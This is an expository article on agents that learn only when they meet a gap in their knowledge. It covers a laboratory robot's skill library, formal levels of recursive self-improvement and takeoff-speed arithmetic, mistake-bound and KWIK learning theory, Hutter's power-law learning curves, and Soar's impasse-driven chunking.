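# Recursive self-improvement in agents that learn only when they meet a gap in their knowledge

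## What it means to learn only at a gap, and why it matters for forecasts

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each round of gains makes an agent better at producing the next. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who in 2001 and 2007 reserved the term for self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at tasks. Some agents learn only when something they need turns out to be missing, whereas the familiar picture is of a machine that works on itself all the time.

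*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed laboratory robot that learns only when it meets a gap in its skills. The robot carries out written biology protocols and keeps a library of skills that have passed its tests. When it receives a protocol for washing a culture plate, its planning software compares each required step with the library. The software finds skills for picking up the pipette, drawing up liquid, emptying the waste and putting things back, but none for tilting the plate, so the robot asks a person to teach it the tilt and then practises. Once the tilt works in at least 60% of practice trials, the robot tests it in the full washing sequence, because a tilt that succeeds alone may still leave the plate in a state that the next step cannot use. If the sequence passes, the robot adds the tilt to the library for use in later protocols.

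### Gaps, and how an agent notices them

The missing tilt is a gap, which is something an agent needs for its present task and does not know or cannot do. Missing facts and missing abilities need different repairs. *Learning to Live* (2026), a work on robots that keep long records of what they observe, gives the example of a search tool that finds every image of an object but does not return the object's position in the room. More reasoning with the same tool will not necessarily produce the position. The agent needs a new operation. Storing a method for working out positions adds to what the agent can do, whereas storing one object's position adds to its memory.

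Not every failure reveals a gap. When a tube sits crooked in BioAgent's capping machine, the robot already has a skill for repositioning tubes, so it straightens the tube and tries again. When a step has spoiled the experiment, for instance by breaking a timing limit, the robot ends the run. It goes back to learning only when it lacks a behaviour it needs.

Gap-triggered learning starts only when an agent meets a gap in its knowledge. It differs from steady study of all available data, which is how developers train a language model on a large body of text before anyone asks it a question. *ReSight* (2026), which presents the memory system behind the object-position example, describes an almost pure case of gap-triggered learning. A coding agent receives a "gap map" with instructions to build only what the map calls for, to extend any tool that already does part of the job, and never to rebuild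 one that works. Real systems mix the two kinds of learning. BioAgent gets some of its arm movements from π0.5, a general robot-control model that was already trained when it came to the laboratory. Gaps determine what the robot learns next, but much of what it starts with came from steady study by others.

Learning then depends on whether the agent detects its gaps, through its own signal or outside feedback. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a test for language-model agents that use software tools, includes a form for the agent to report a gap itself. The agent must name the capability it could not find, and it can also list the tools it tried and why they failed. BioAgent compares requirements with its library before it moves, and a monitoring program reports failures while it runs. For plate washing, the planner flagged seven of the 24 required skills as gaps, and a reference check confirmed seven.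 That is a good result on a small sample, but it is partly due to people having reviewed the list of requirements before the planner used it. An agent that had to work out a task's requirements unaided would have more chances to overlook something.

### Knowing more, and getting better at learning

BioAgent's records are a clear example of accumulation, which is simply knowing more. The robot began with an empty skill library and acquired all 20 skills required for its first protocol, which involved treating a plate with liquid and loading it into an incubator. For plate washing, it reused 17 skills unchanged, revised two and acquired five, so the library grew to 25. Human participation fell from 360 minutes to 114.

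About 234 of the 246 minutes of human time saved in the second protocol came from the robot having fewer gaps to close. The time per gap fell only from 18 minutes to a little over 16, and the robot asked for teaching about 1.3 times per gap in both protocols. Two protocols are weak evidence, and a revision may be easier to teach than a new skill, but the figures suggest that the robot knew more by the second protocol and still needed nearly as much human time to learn each new thing.

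For recursion, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use a robot that is learning to grasp. If the robot corrects its movements after failed grasps, it grasps better. Suppose it also notices that its training data contain too few examples of slipping, changes the way it collects data, and keeps the new method for later training. It has then altered the process that produces its abilities. Han and colleagues write *x* for what the robot has learned, *D* for its recent experience and φ for the improver, the part of a system that finds, writes and proposes improvements (they also count the procedures that accept changes). One round of learning is then

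$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t).$$

In the first equation, the current improver turns experience into new abilities through an update *U*. In the second, a revision step *R* turns the current improver into the one that will run the next round. If the improver φ never changes, the agent can accumulate skills indefinitely without recursion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction. It counts a retained change as recursive when the change alters how the next improvement comes about, and it excludes repeated updates to memory or skills under a fixed rule.

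BioAgent is close to that line. It keeps scores of how well each control method has worked for each type of operation, and uses them when it builds the next skill. But its designers wrote the rule that turns scores into choices, and the robot does not rewrite it. Han and colleagues treat gathering statistics under an unchanged procedure as running that procedure, which would make BioAgent a case of accumulation. The distinction depends on whether the agent uses an item to act or to go on learning, not on whether the item is a skill, a program or a set of model weights, since a stored program can encode either a grasp or a schedule of experiments.

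A changed improver can also be a worse one. Han and colleagues therefore grade the evidence in four levels:

- L0: the agent adapts within one attempt and loses the change at the next reset.
- L1: it keeps a gain that helps in later, independent attempts.
- L2: it revises part of its own improvement process, and the revision governs later learning.
- L3: the revised process yields larger gains than the old one from the same starting point, with the same resources and under independent tests.

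BioAgent's results support L1. The slip-conscious grasper would reach L2 as soon as it reused its new way of collecting data, and would need a controlled comparison to reach L3. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), an agent makes a recursive gain when it helps to produce a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The paper uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when such gains continue along a sequence of systems. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes running the same improver with and without the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, a control that fits gap-triggered agents well.

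How far an agent can improve itself depends on which of its parts it can change and which only its designers can change. BioAgent can change its skills, its stored task sequences and its control model, but not its planner, its monitor or the 60% threshold. The changeable and fixed parts need not all belong to a single machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can pass through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing hardware together, without any program rewriting itself.

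### A comment thread from 2008

The idea appears informally in the comments under "Is That Your True Rejection?", a post by Yudkowsky about people who dismissed his views on AI because he had no doctorate. *Seq Rerun Is That Your True Rejection?*, a later notice on the forum LessWrong, dates the post to 6 December 2008. In a discussion of what formal education provides, a commenter called poke argued that it exposes people to subjects they would be unlikely to meet by themselves. Another, billswift, defended autodidacts: "the self-taught will simply extend their knowledge when a lack appears to them."

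A commenter replying to billswift called this point key to the growth of any intelligent agent, whatever it is made of, but put the emphasis on "when a lack appears" rather than "will simply extend". The commenter argued that picking up regularities someone has already worked out is relatively easy, while finding something both new and useful is far harder, and keeps getting harder, because the space of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

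The reply offered no measurements to support its claim about growing difficulty, but the distinction is sound, and BioAgent shows why it matters. The robot needs only a short lesson to learn to tilt a plate because a person in the room already knows how. If the gap had been a washing method that no biologist had yet found, there would have been nobody to ask, and the 16 or 18 minutes per gap would not help predict how long filling it would take. Poke's remark also raises a separate problem for billswift's autodidact. A lack has to *appear*, and someone who has never heard of a technique may not notice its absence.

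Another objection in the thread, about the part of the agent that can change, was that recursive self-improvement is impossible because it requires perfect self-knowledge, which no mind can have. A reply described an agent built from documented modules, some labelled as black boxes with known behaviour, that could be altered piece by piece. BioAgent partly supports this reply, since it can add a skill without fully understanding itself, by checking what must hold before and after the skill runs. But its library of pipetting skills doesn't show whether the same approach would work for rewriting an improver, which is a harder problem.

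### Four questions, and what they have to do with speed

Gap-triggered agents differ from one another chiefly in their answers to four questions. BioAgent and ReSight give these:

| Question | BioAgent | ReSight |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers learning? | A protocol or a recovery needs a skill that the library lacks | A task proves hard with the existing tools |
| Where does the missing knowledge come from? | Human demonstrations and existing control tools | Programs from earlier exploration of the robot's recordings |
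| What may the agent change in itself? | Skills, task sequences and the control model | Tools, skills and the programs that build its memory; task-by-task learning leaves the base model alone |
| Who checks the change? | People review the requirements; the robot's monitor tests skills in sequence | The coding agent runs each tool on test recordings before submitting it |

The table does not list every answer to the second question. *MCP-Zero* (2025) presents an agent that looks for an existing tool when it lacks one, and compares it with Alita, an agent that searches the web for code and builds the missing tool. The paper suggests combining the two approaches, so that an agent searches for a tool first, builds one only if nothing fits, and then registers the new tool so that others can find it.

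These answers matter for forecasts of takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds that recursive improvement could make that transition "explosive", particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities. Forecasters disagree about where such a loop would run and how strong it would be. A simpler limit applies to an agent that learns only when it meets a gap, since it can learn no faster than it meets gaps.

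Suppose a laboratory gives BioAgent one new protocol a month, and each contains seven gaps, as plate washing did. The robot then acquires or revises seven skills a month, which takes about two hours of a person's time. If it learned ten times as fast, it would still acquire or revise seven a month and would spend more time idle. Seven is probably an overestimate, since the robot will meet fewer gaps as its library fills.

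An agent can get past this limit by running as many copies, by looking for gaps, or by making up tasks that expose them. A hundred copies in a hundred laboratories meet more gaps per month than one does. If each copy shares what it learns with all the others, which is called pooling, a person has to teach each shared skill only once; otherwise the copies would ask for the same lessons repeatedly, and human teaching time would become the bottleneck. An agent that finds or invents tasks it fails at no longer depends on its users to supply them, but it needs some way to tell useful gaps from pointless ones.

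Once gaps are plentiful, the time and effort needed to close each one start to matter, and the remaining answers affect how much is needed. Learning from a human teacher takes a different amount of effort from searching for something nobody knows. If the improver belongs to the fixed part, the agent cannot revise its way of learning to reduce that effort. Checking also takes time. BioAgent's plate-washing sequence went through three rounds of validation before the robot could register it.

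Progress does not necessarily slow when each improvement takes more resources than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across many industries, and argues that progress can still speed up when more contributors work in parallel and share their results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) suggests that systems whose lasting gains consist of procedures and tested skills will have a growing toolbox, while the underlying model's raw capability grows much more slowly. BioAgent's 25 skills, which each took nearly the same resources to teach, resemble that toolbox.

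## Learners that update only after a mistake or an admission of ignorance

Learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proofs about how much experience a learner needs, includes models of gap-triggered learning that are simple enough to solve exactly. In these models, the learner receives a question and updates only if it answers wrongly or has no answer. Most of these models can be illustrated with a laboratory agent that has to predict whether a cell sample will survive a centrifuge run at a given speed. The speed dial runs from 0 to 1,023, and the sample survives every setting up to some limit, unknown to the agent, and none above it. Setting 0 is always safe, so there are 1,024 possible limits. Each possible limit is a hypothesis, and together they form the agent's hypothesis class.

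### Learning from mistakes

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that must answer every question. In each trial, the learner receives an example, predicts yes or no, and finds out whether it was right. Littlestone counted mistakes in the worst case, in which an adversary picks both the true rule and the order of the examples.

The halving algorithm, which Littlestone restated from earlier work, is the simplest way to keep that count low:

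1. Start with a list of every hypothesis in the class.
2. When a question arrives, let each hypothesis on the list vote, and give the majority's answer.
3. If the answer turns out to be wrong, strike out every hypothesis that voted for it.

At least half the list voted for any answer the learner gives, so each mistake removes at least half the list. The true hypothesis never votes wrongly and so always stays on it. After *M* mistakes on a class *C* of |*C*| hypotheses, therefore,

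$$1 \le \frac{|C|}{2^M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |C|.$$

For the centrifuge, the limit is log₂ 1,024, or 10 mistakes. An adversary can force all 10 by asking about setting 512, where the vote splits evenly, and ruling the learner's answer wrong. It then does the same at the middle of the remaining range each time.

In its usual form the algorithm also strikes out hypotheses after correct answers. Littlestone points out that the same proof covers a learner that changes its list only after mistakes, as in the steps above, so learning only at gaps does not raise the worst-case bound on mistakes. In other cases it can lead to many more mistakes than updating every time. Suppose the true limit is 0 and the questions count down from 1,023 to 1. A learner that updates every time strikes out one limit per question and makes at most one mistake, on the last question. The mistake-only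 learner keeps those limits on its list after correct answers, still counts them in the majority vote, and makes nine or ten mistakes, depending on how it breaks ties.

The mistake bound limits how much the agent has left to learn, but not how long that learning takes. As Littlestone notes, the adversary could repeat one familiar example any number of times before showing a new one, so the agent might take an afternoon or a decade to make ten mistakes.

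### Being right or saying "I don't know"

The halving learner gets at most ten answers wrong, but it gives no warning of which ones. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a stricter standard, called KWIK after the title. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" and then receive the correct answer. Any other answer it gives must be correct (or, in the general definition, accurate to within a chosen margin with high probability). Its success is measured by how few times it says "I don't know".

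For a finite hypothesis class *H* without noise, Li and colleagues give an enumeration algorithm. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps a list of the remaining hypotheses, but it gives an answer only when they all agree. If any two disagree, the learner admits ignorance, is told the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. At least one of the two must be wrong, so each admission shortens the list by at least one. One hypothesis always remains, so the learner makes at most |*H*| − 1 admissions.

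With 1,024 possible limits, the learner admits ignorance at most 1,023 times, and testing the settings in descending order from 1,023 reaches that maximum. At setting 1,023, only the hypothesis "the limit is 1,023" predicts that the sample survives. This single disagreement forces the learner to admit ignorance, and seeing the sample die rules out only that hypothesis. The same happens at each setting from 1,022 down to 1.

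An agent that must never be silently wrong can therefore need about a hundred admissions of ignorance for every mistake made by an agent that follows the majority vote. A wrong majority vote rules out at least half the list, whereas an admission may rule out only a single dissenting hypothesis. But 1,023 admissions is the worst case. If the settings arrive at random, the centrifuge agent admits ignorance at most about 14 times on average, because early answers rule out wide ranges of the dial.

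Random order helps much less when the agent is looking for one exception. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a class in which exactly one input has the answer "yes". A learner that answers "no" until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows every answer. A KWIK learner has to admit ignorance at every new input until it finds the exception. With 1,024 inputs, that means up to 1,023 admissions, or about half that on average if the inputs come in random order.

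A learner that may make even a few mistakes needs far fewer admissions of ignorance. Sayedi and colleagues allow one mistake and use a threshold of √|*H*|, which is 32 for the centrifuge. The learner gives the majority answer when fewer than 32 hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise admits ignorance. Each admission then removes at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 admissions before the first mistake. After a mistake, fewer than 32 hypotheses are left, and the learner can finish by enumeration. The total is therefore fewer than 64 admissions, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about √(2|*H*|), or 45. For *k* permitted mistakes, their general bound is (*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)).

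| Mistakes allowed, with 1,024 hypotheses | Admissions needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Allowing the learner one mistake instead of none saves far more admissions of ignorance than all further mistakes combined. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a mistake does and whether anyone notices it. Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, but in the standard KWIK model it sees the answer only when it admits ignorance.

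Li and colleagues give an example in which a learner that waits for mistakes never finds the best path. An agent travels repeatedly across a small network by one of three paths. It knows three features of every link, and the cost of a link is a weighted sum of those features, but it does not know the weights. It tries the middle path, which costs 13. Equal weights would explain every cost it has seen and predict a cost of 14 for the top path, so an agent that trusts this guess takes the middle path forever. The top path actually costs 12, but the agent's predictions about the path it uses are all correct, so it never starts learning again. A KWIK agent recognizes that its observations don't determine the cost of one kind of link on the top path, so it tries that path and discovers the lower cost.

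In the terms used for BioAgent, the mistake-bound learner needs outside feedback to detect a gap, while the KWIK learner has its own signal. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on training systems to predict human answers, describes using such a signal so that the system predicts where it is reliable and people supply training data where it is not. The enumeration algorithm's signal is exact only because the algorithm holds a complete list of what might be true. A language model has no such list, and experiments are needed to find out whether it can notice its own ignorance.

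### Why these learners stop

After ten mistakes or 1,023 admissions, the centrifuge agent knows the limit. For any fixed finite class that contains the truth, the size of the class limits how much an agent can learn from gaps in its knowledge. The learning is not recursive, because the agent changes its list but never its rule for voting and striking out. This corresponds to Han and colleagues' case of an improver φ that never changes.

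A changing environment can keep an agent learning. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the usual aim of finding a good policy efficiently with settings in which the best agents never stop learning. If a technician services the centrifuge and the limit changes, the old answer is wrong and the agent has a new gap, which it may not notice. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis left sees no disagreement, so it asks nothing and keeps giving a wrong answer with full confidence. Li and colleagues guarantee accuracy on the assumption that the correct hypothesis is in the learner's hypothesis class, and they leave the other case as an open problem.

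Another way is to let the hypothesis class grow. Doubling it adds one to the halving algorithm's bound and 1,024 to the KWIK bound of the centrifuge agent, so an agent that can tolerate mistakes can consider many more possibilities. Littlestone describes a learner that builds new concepts from a library of old ones and has to find the few that matter for the next. For certain classes of rules, the number of mistakes Littlestone's main algorithm makes grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant items, and the algorithm doesn't need to list every hypothesis. This is encouraging for agents with growing libraries, like BioAgent, because an irrelevant skill adds few mistakes to learning the next concept. The result covers choosing among items already in the library but doesn't show how to invent good ones.

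A class can also be infinite from the start, but this does not always produce endless gaps. There are infinitely many ways to weight the three features in the network example, yet without noise a KWIK learner needs at most three admissions of ignorance, because each new observation determines the costs of many links at once. The gaps go on forever only if there is always something left to learn that earlier lessons do not imply.

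### A supply of gaps that never runs out

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner that updates only after a mistake. It faces an endless list of separate lessons, and each task requires one of them. If the lesson has come up before, the learner recalls the answer; otherwise it fails, sees the answer and stores it. Li and colleagues give nearly the same algorithm for finite sets of inputs, where the number of admissions of ignorance cannot exceed the number of inputs. With an endless list there is no such limit, and the number depends on how often new gaps appear.

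Call the probability that a task requires lesson *i* θᵢ. The learner meets a new gap at lesson *i* if that lesson was absent from all *n* earlier tasks, which has probability (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, and then comes up in the next one. Adding over all lessons gives the chance that the next task shows a new gap:

$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n .$$

Hutter then supposes that the lessons follow Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and a long tail of others is rare. The *i*-th most common lesson has a probability proportional to i^−(1+a), where a larger *a* means a thinner tail. The result follows from asking which lessons the learner has probably met after *n* tasks:

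- A lesson much more common than one in *n* has almost certainly come up already, and one much rarer almost certainly has not. The boundary lies where θᵢ is about 1/*n*.
- Leaving out constants, that means i^−(1+a) = 1/n, so the boundary is at lesson number n^(1/(1+a)). This is roughly how many lessons the learner knows.
- The chance of a new gap is roughly the total probability of the lessons beyond the boundary. For a Zipf tail that starts at lesson *i*, the total is proportional to i^−a, which here comes to n^(−a/(1+a)).

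With *b* = *a*/(1 + *a*), then,

$$E_n \propto n^{-b}, \qquad L_n \propto n^{1-b},$$

where *Lₙ* is the number of lessons learned. The two agree with each other, because every new gap adds one lesson, and adding up n^−b over *n* tasks gives a total that grows as n^(1−b). Hutter reaches the same exponents by a more careful integral, which also supplies the constants.

For example, when *a* = 1, *b* is one half. If lesson *i* occurs with probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), the probabilities add up to one and approach 1/*i*² far down the list. Half of all tasks then need the most common lesson, a sixth need the next and a twelfth need the one after. With Hutter's constants, the chance of a new gap is about 0.886/√*n* and the number of lessons is about 1.77√*n*.

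| Tasks completed | Chance that the next task shows a new gap | Lessons learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | about 18 |
| 400 | 4.4% | about 35 |
| 1,600 | 2.2% | about 71 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | about 177 |

The agent needs four times as much experience to halve its gap rate or to double the number of lessons it has learned. After 10,000 tasks it fails fewer than one in a hundred, which is good for the user, but its learning has slowed from a new lesson about every 11 tasks to one every 113.

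Halving the gap rate takes 2^(1/b) times as much experience, which is 2,048 times as much at *a* = 0.1, another value that Hutter tested. Such an agent keeps failing, and keeps learning, for a very long time. Ten times as many tasks give it about eight times as many lessons, compared with about three times as many at *a* = 1.

The same formula covers pooling. A hundred copies that each complete 100 tasks and share everything have the experience of one agent after 10,000 tasks. With *a* = 1, they learn about 177 lessons together, ten times as many as one copy would learn alone. The increase is tenfold rather than a hundredfold because the copies often meet lessons that another copy has already learned.

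The number of lessons grows without limit but more slowly than the number of tasks, so an agent that asks for help once per new lesson asks less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) requires this of an agent that can consult a mentor when errors may be catastrophic. The agent should come to do nearly as well as the mentor while its rate of questions falls to zero.

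### What happens when the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that the list of lessons is endless, but a real list may end. If there are only 25 lessons, all equally common, the chance of meeting a new gap after *n* tasks is (1 − 1/25)ⁿ. That is under 2% after 100 tasks and less than one in ten million after 400, while the Zipf learner with *a* = 1 still meets a new gap in 4.4% of tasks after 400. Hutter treated each distinct word in the first 20,469 words of a book as a lesson and found that the error followed a power law fairly well at first and then fell faster, as it must when only finitely many words are left. An agent's early record can therefore suggest that the supply of gaps is endless even when it is about to run out.

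Early records are also noisy. Each task either reveals a new gap or does not, and Hutter shows that the scatter in a single run's gap rate becomes large compared with its average. The running total of gaps is much steadier, and in his model one run of 500 tasks or more gives an excellent estimate. BioAgent's two protocols are far too few to estimate an exponent.

In the model, tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so what the agent knows has no effect on which tasks it gets or how fast they come. Real tasks arrive in clumps. A laboratory robot that runs the same assay for a month meets few new gaps, then many when the project changes. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, notes that words also come in bursts and that correlations between them stretch over long distances. Clumping need not change the long-run exponent,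 since Dębowski derives the same growth in distinct items for a broad family of sources with stable statistics, with a further condition for those with long-range dependence. If the statistics drift, no such result supports the forecast, and the gap rate can rise again.

The predicted gap rate also assumes that one exposure is enough to learn a lesson. If each lesson took *k* exposures, the learner would know only those that come up at least about *k* times in *n* tasks. The exponent would stay the same, but the gap rate would be higher by a factor of k^b, so with *a* = 1 a learner that needed four exposures would fail twice as often. Noise can make *k* much larger. Li and colleagues' bound for learning how often a biased coin lands heads requires 185 observations to be within 0.1 of the true figure with 95% confidence. Hutter finds that noisy answers add a separate error term, which shrinks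 as 1/√*n* or 1/*n* depending on how one measures error, but otherwise leave the power law unchanged. None of these results accounts for forgetting, which would turn old lessons back into gaps.

The most doubtful assumption is that no lesson helps with any other. A skill library like BioAgent's is valuable largely because old skills can be reused for new work. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, defend a version of the assumption for neural networks. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which it learns in order of how often it needs them. When they sorted a language model's behaviour into such skills, the frequencies roughly followed the kind of power law needed to explain the model's measured improvement, though they call the finding tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model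 usually underestimates how fast performance improves with training, as one would expect if some skills make others easier to learn.

Shared structure can also delay progress. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated artificial data from layers of rules, in which each symbol expands into a group of simpler ones. They gave the rules in one layer Zipf frequencies and worked out how fast deep networks should learn. When the task is to name the top-level category, the error eventually falls with Hutter's exponent *a*/(1 + *a*), and their experiments agree. But the power law begins only after a long initial phase, which lasts more than 10,000 examples with two layers, 100 symbols and 100 rules per symbol. When the task is to predict the next symbol, which is how developers train language models,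 the long-run exponent depends on the layered structure and not on *a*.

Measurements on language models are another reason not to apply Hutter's exponent to them. Dębowski derives an exponent of 0.2 for improvement with more data, using formulas of Hutter's type and estimates of how the information in text grows with its length. Kaplan and colleagues, whose measurements he cites, found about 0.095. Halving the avoidable part of a model's error would take 32 times the data at 0.2 and nearly 1,500 times at 0.095. Hutter calls his own model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but argues that it captures a true reason for the power laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formula with no adjustable constants closely matches the exponents measured for small language models trained on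 two collections of text. The formula uses only how quickly the correlation between two words fades with distance and how much each additional word of context reduces uncertainty about the next word.

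## Soar, which learns when it cannot decide what to do next

The halving learner and the KWIK learner both depend on someone to supply the right answer, but Soar first tries to work out the answer from what it already knows. Soar is a cognitive architecture, which is software that provides a general-purpose agent's memories and decision-making machinery. A programmer adds the knowledge for a particular task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019), and researchers still use and extend it. Soar learns when its knowledge doesn't determine what to do next, whereas AERA, a later architecture, learns when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly.

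### One decision, and what happens when it fails

Soar treats every task as a search. A state describes a situation, and an operator is an action that turns one state into another, such as a legal move in chess. Soar's knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules, which it compares with a working memory that holds the current state and goals. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe a decision that runs roughly as follows:

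1. Every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires, all of them in parallel. Some rules add detail to the description of the state, some propose operators, and some add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject a third.
2. New information may set off further rules, so this continues until no more can fire.
3. A fixed procedure then reads the preferences. If one operator comes out ahead, Soar selects it, applies it and starts the next decision. If several come out equal, Soar picks one at random.
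4. If the preferences do not settle the matter, Soar has reached an impasse.

Laird and colleagues distinguish four kinds of impasse. The examples here come from a sliding-tile puzzle.

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several candidates remain and no preference separates them | Three tiles could move, and no rule ranks them |
| Conflict | Two candidates are each "better" than the other | One rule ranks tile 8 above tile 2, another the reverse |
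| No-change | The rules suggest nothing further | Soar has chosen "put the gap in the centre" but has no rule for doing it |
| Rejection | The preferences exclude every candidate | Rules forbid all the available moves |

They had not yet come across a conflict in practice when they wrote. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the current version's failures more simply: Soar has no operator to consider, cannot choose between several, or has chosen one it lacks the knowledge to apply.

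An impasse lets Soar detect a gap in its knowledge without outside feedback or the complete list of what might be true that the KWIK learner needed. But an impasse reveals only missing or contradictory knowledge. If a false rule gives a clear preference, Soar follows it without reaching an impasse.

Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a temporary workspace for resolving the impasse. Soar can use all of its knowledge there. If it gets stuck again inside the substate, it creates another substate below the first. When Soar has no more specific knowledge, it uses default rules, which handle a tie by trying out each candidate to see where it leads.

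### From an impasse to a new rule

Laird and colleagues work through an example from the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell. At the start, the top row is 2, 3, 1, the middle row is empty, 8, 4, and the bottom row is 7, 6, 5. When the puzzle is solved, the tiles run in order clockwise from the top left corner, and the centre is empty.

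Soar was given a plan that first brings the empty cell to the centre, then places tile 1, then tile 2 and so on. Soar selects the first step but has no rule for carrying it out, which is a no-change impasse. In a substate, it considers sliding tile 8 left, tile 2 down or tile 7 up. It has no preference among the three, so it opens a second substate to break the tie by evaluating them. It starts with tile 8 but has no rule for rating the move, so it opens a third substate and tries the move on an internal copy of the board. The empty cell lands in the centre, so Soar rates the move a "success", which resolves the tie, and then makes the move.

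As each substate closes, Soar's learning mechanism, which is called chunking, can turn the work done there into a new rule, or chunk. It collects the facts that existed before the impasse and that the problem solving used. These become the rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces the labels of particular objects with variables, so that the rule can match other objects in the same arrangement. In words, the third substate yields this rule:

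> If Soar is evaluating a move that puts the empty cell where it should be, and every tile is either in place or irrelevant to this step, then rate the move a success.

The rule does not mention tile 8, because nothing in the substate depended on the tile's number. A second rule, learned from the tie, directly creates a preference for the successful move. When a similar position comes up, these rules fire in the first phase of the decision, and the impasse does not recur.

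Chunking can also produce rules that skip the moves needed to reach a result. For example, solving a step such as "place tile 3" could produce a rule that jumps straight to a board with that tile in place. This is useful for planning, but a robot with a physical puzzle would then record tiles as moved when it had never touched them. Laird and colleagues avoided this by switching chunking off for the part of the task that moved the tiles, but they had no general solution.

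Rules learned in one part of the puzzle often apply in another. The full solution consists of 35 stored sequences of moves, and Soar needs a rule for each choice in them. It would need 170 rules if each applied to only one sequence. Sequences that end in the same moves, or that are rotations or reflections of one another, can share rules, which reduces the total to 61. Soar learned all 61 in three carefully chosen trials. But it was too slow to find the longest sequences by itself, so a person told it which move to try first at each tie, and Soar tested each suggestion before learning from it.

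### What chunking can add

The Eight Puzzle rules followed entirely from the legal moves, the goal and the way of searching that Soar already had. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich distinguished symbol-level learning, which makes a system quicker or more effective at using what it already knows, from knowledge-level learning, which lets it reach conclusions that did not follow from its earlier knowledge. Chunking from internal reasoning is symbol-level learning. It can save Soar a long search through the puzzle, but it cannot teach Soar that a certain block explodes when a robot grasps it.

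The distinction is less sharp for an agent with limited time. If Soar would need a year of searching to find a solution, it does not have that solution in practice. If a few rules cut the search to a minute, Soar can do something new, although it has gained no new facts. Symbol-level learning can therefore extend an agent's abilities, but only to what the agent could work out from its existing knowledge with unlimited time.

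New facts must come from outside, and chunking does not simply copy them into rules. Laird and colleagues specify that Soar forms no chunk when a substate's result does not depend on earlier information, for example when an object arrives as input. But if Soar reasons with outside information, the resulting rule can include it.

The current version of Soar also learns in other ways. Laird describes a semantic memory for facts, an episodic memory that automatically stores snapshots of working memory as it changes, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numerical values of some rules after rewards. Neither episodic memory nor reinforcement learning requires an impasse. Like BioAgent, Soar now combines gap-triggered learning with learning that happens steadily.

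Soar can learn new rules, facts, episodes and numerical values, but learning cannot change its modules, the connections between them, the decision procedure or chunking itself. Soar uses new chunks untested, whereas BioAgent requires a new skill to pass in sequence. A chunk summarizes reasoning that Soar has just carried out, so it is normally as reliable as the rules behind that reasoning, and it repeats their errors.

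Laird and colleagues wanted a learning mechanism that could improve every aspect of the system. They cited a problem that the researcher Tom Mitchell had called the wandering bottleneck, in which whatever learning cannot improve comes to take up most of the effort. They argued that Soar could avoid this because any of its decisions can lead to an impasse, from which it can learn. They conceded that Soar could not yet learn new ways of representing a problem. Chunking also could not improve the machinery that matches rules against working memory, which later became such a bottleneck.

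### Asking a teacher at an impasse

Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, built an agent on Soar that fills its gaps by asking a person. The agent, Instructo-Soar, controls a simulated robot arm and takes instructions in English. In one exchange, the teacher tells it to push a green button. The task is new to it, so it reaches an impasse and asks how. The teacher tells it to move to the grey table, which it can do, and then to move above the button, which it cannot do from its present position. It asks again, and the teacher tells it to raise the arm. After that one hint, it can complete the move. The teacher then tells it to lower the arm and says the task is finished.

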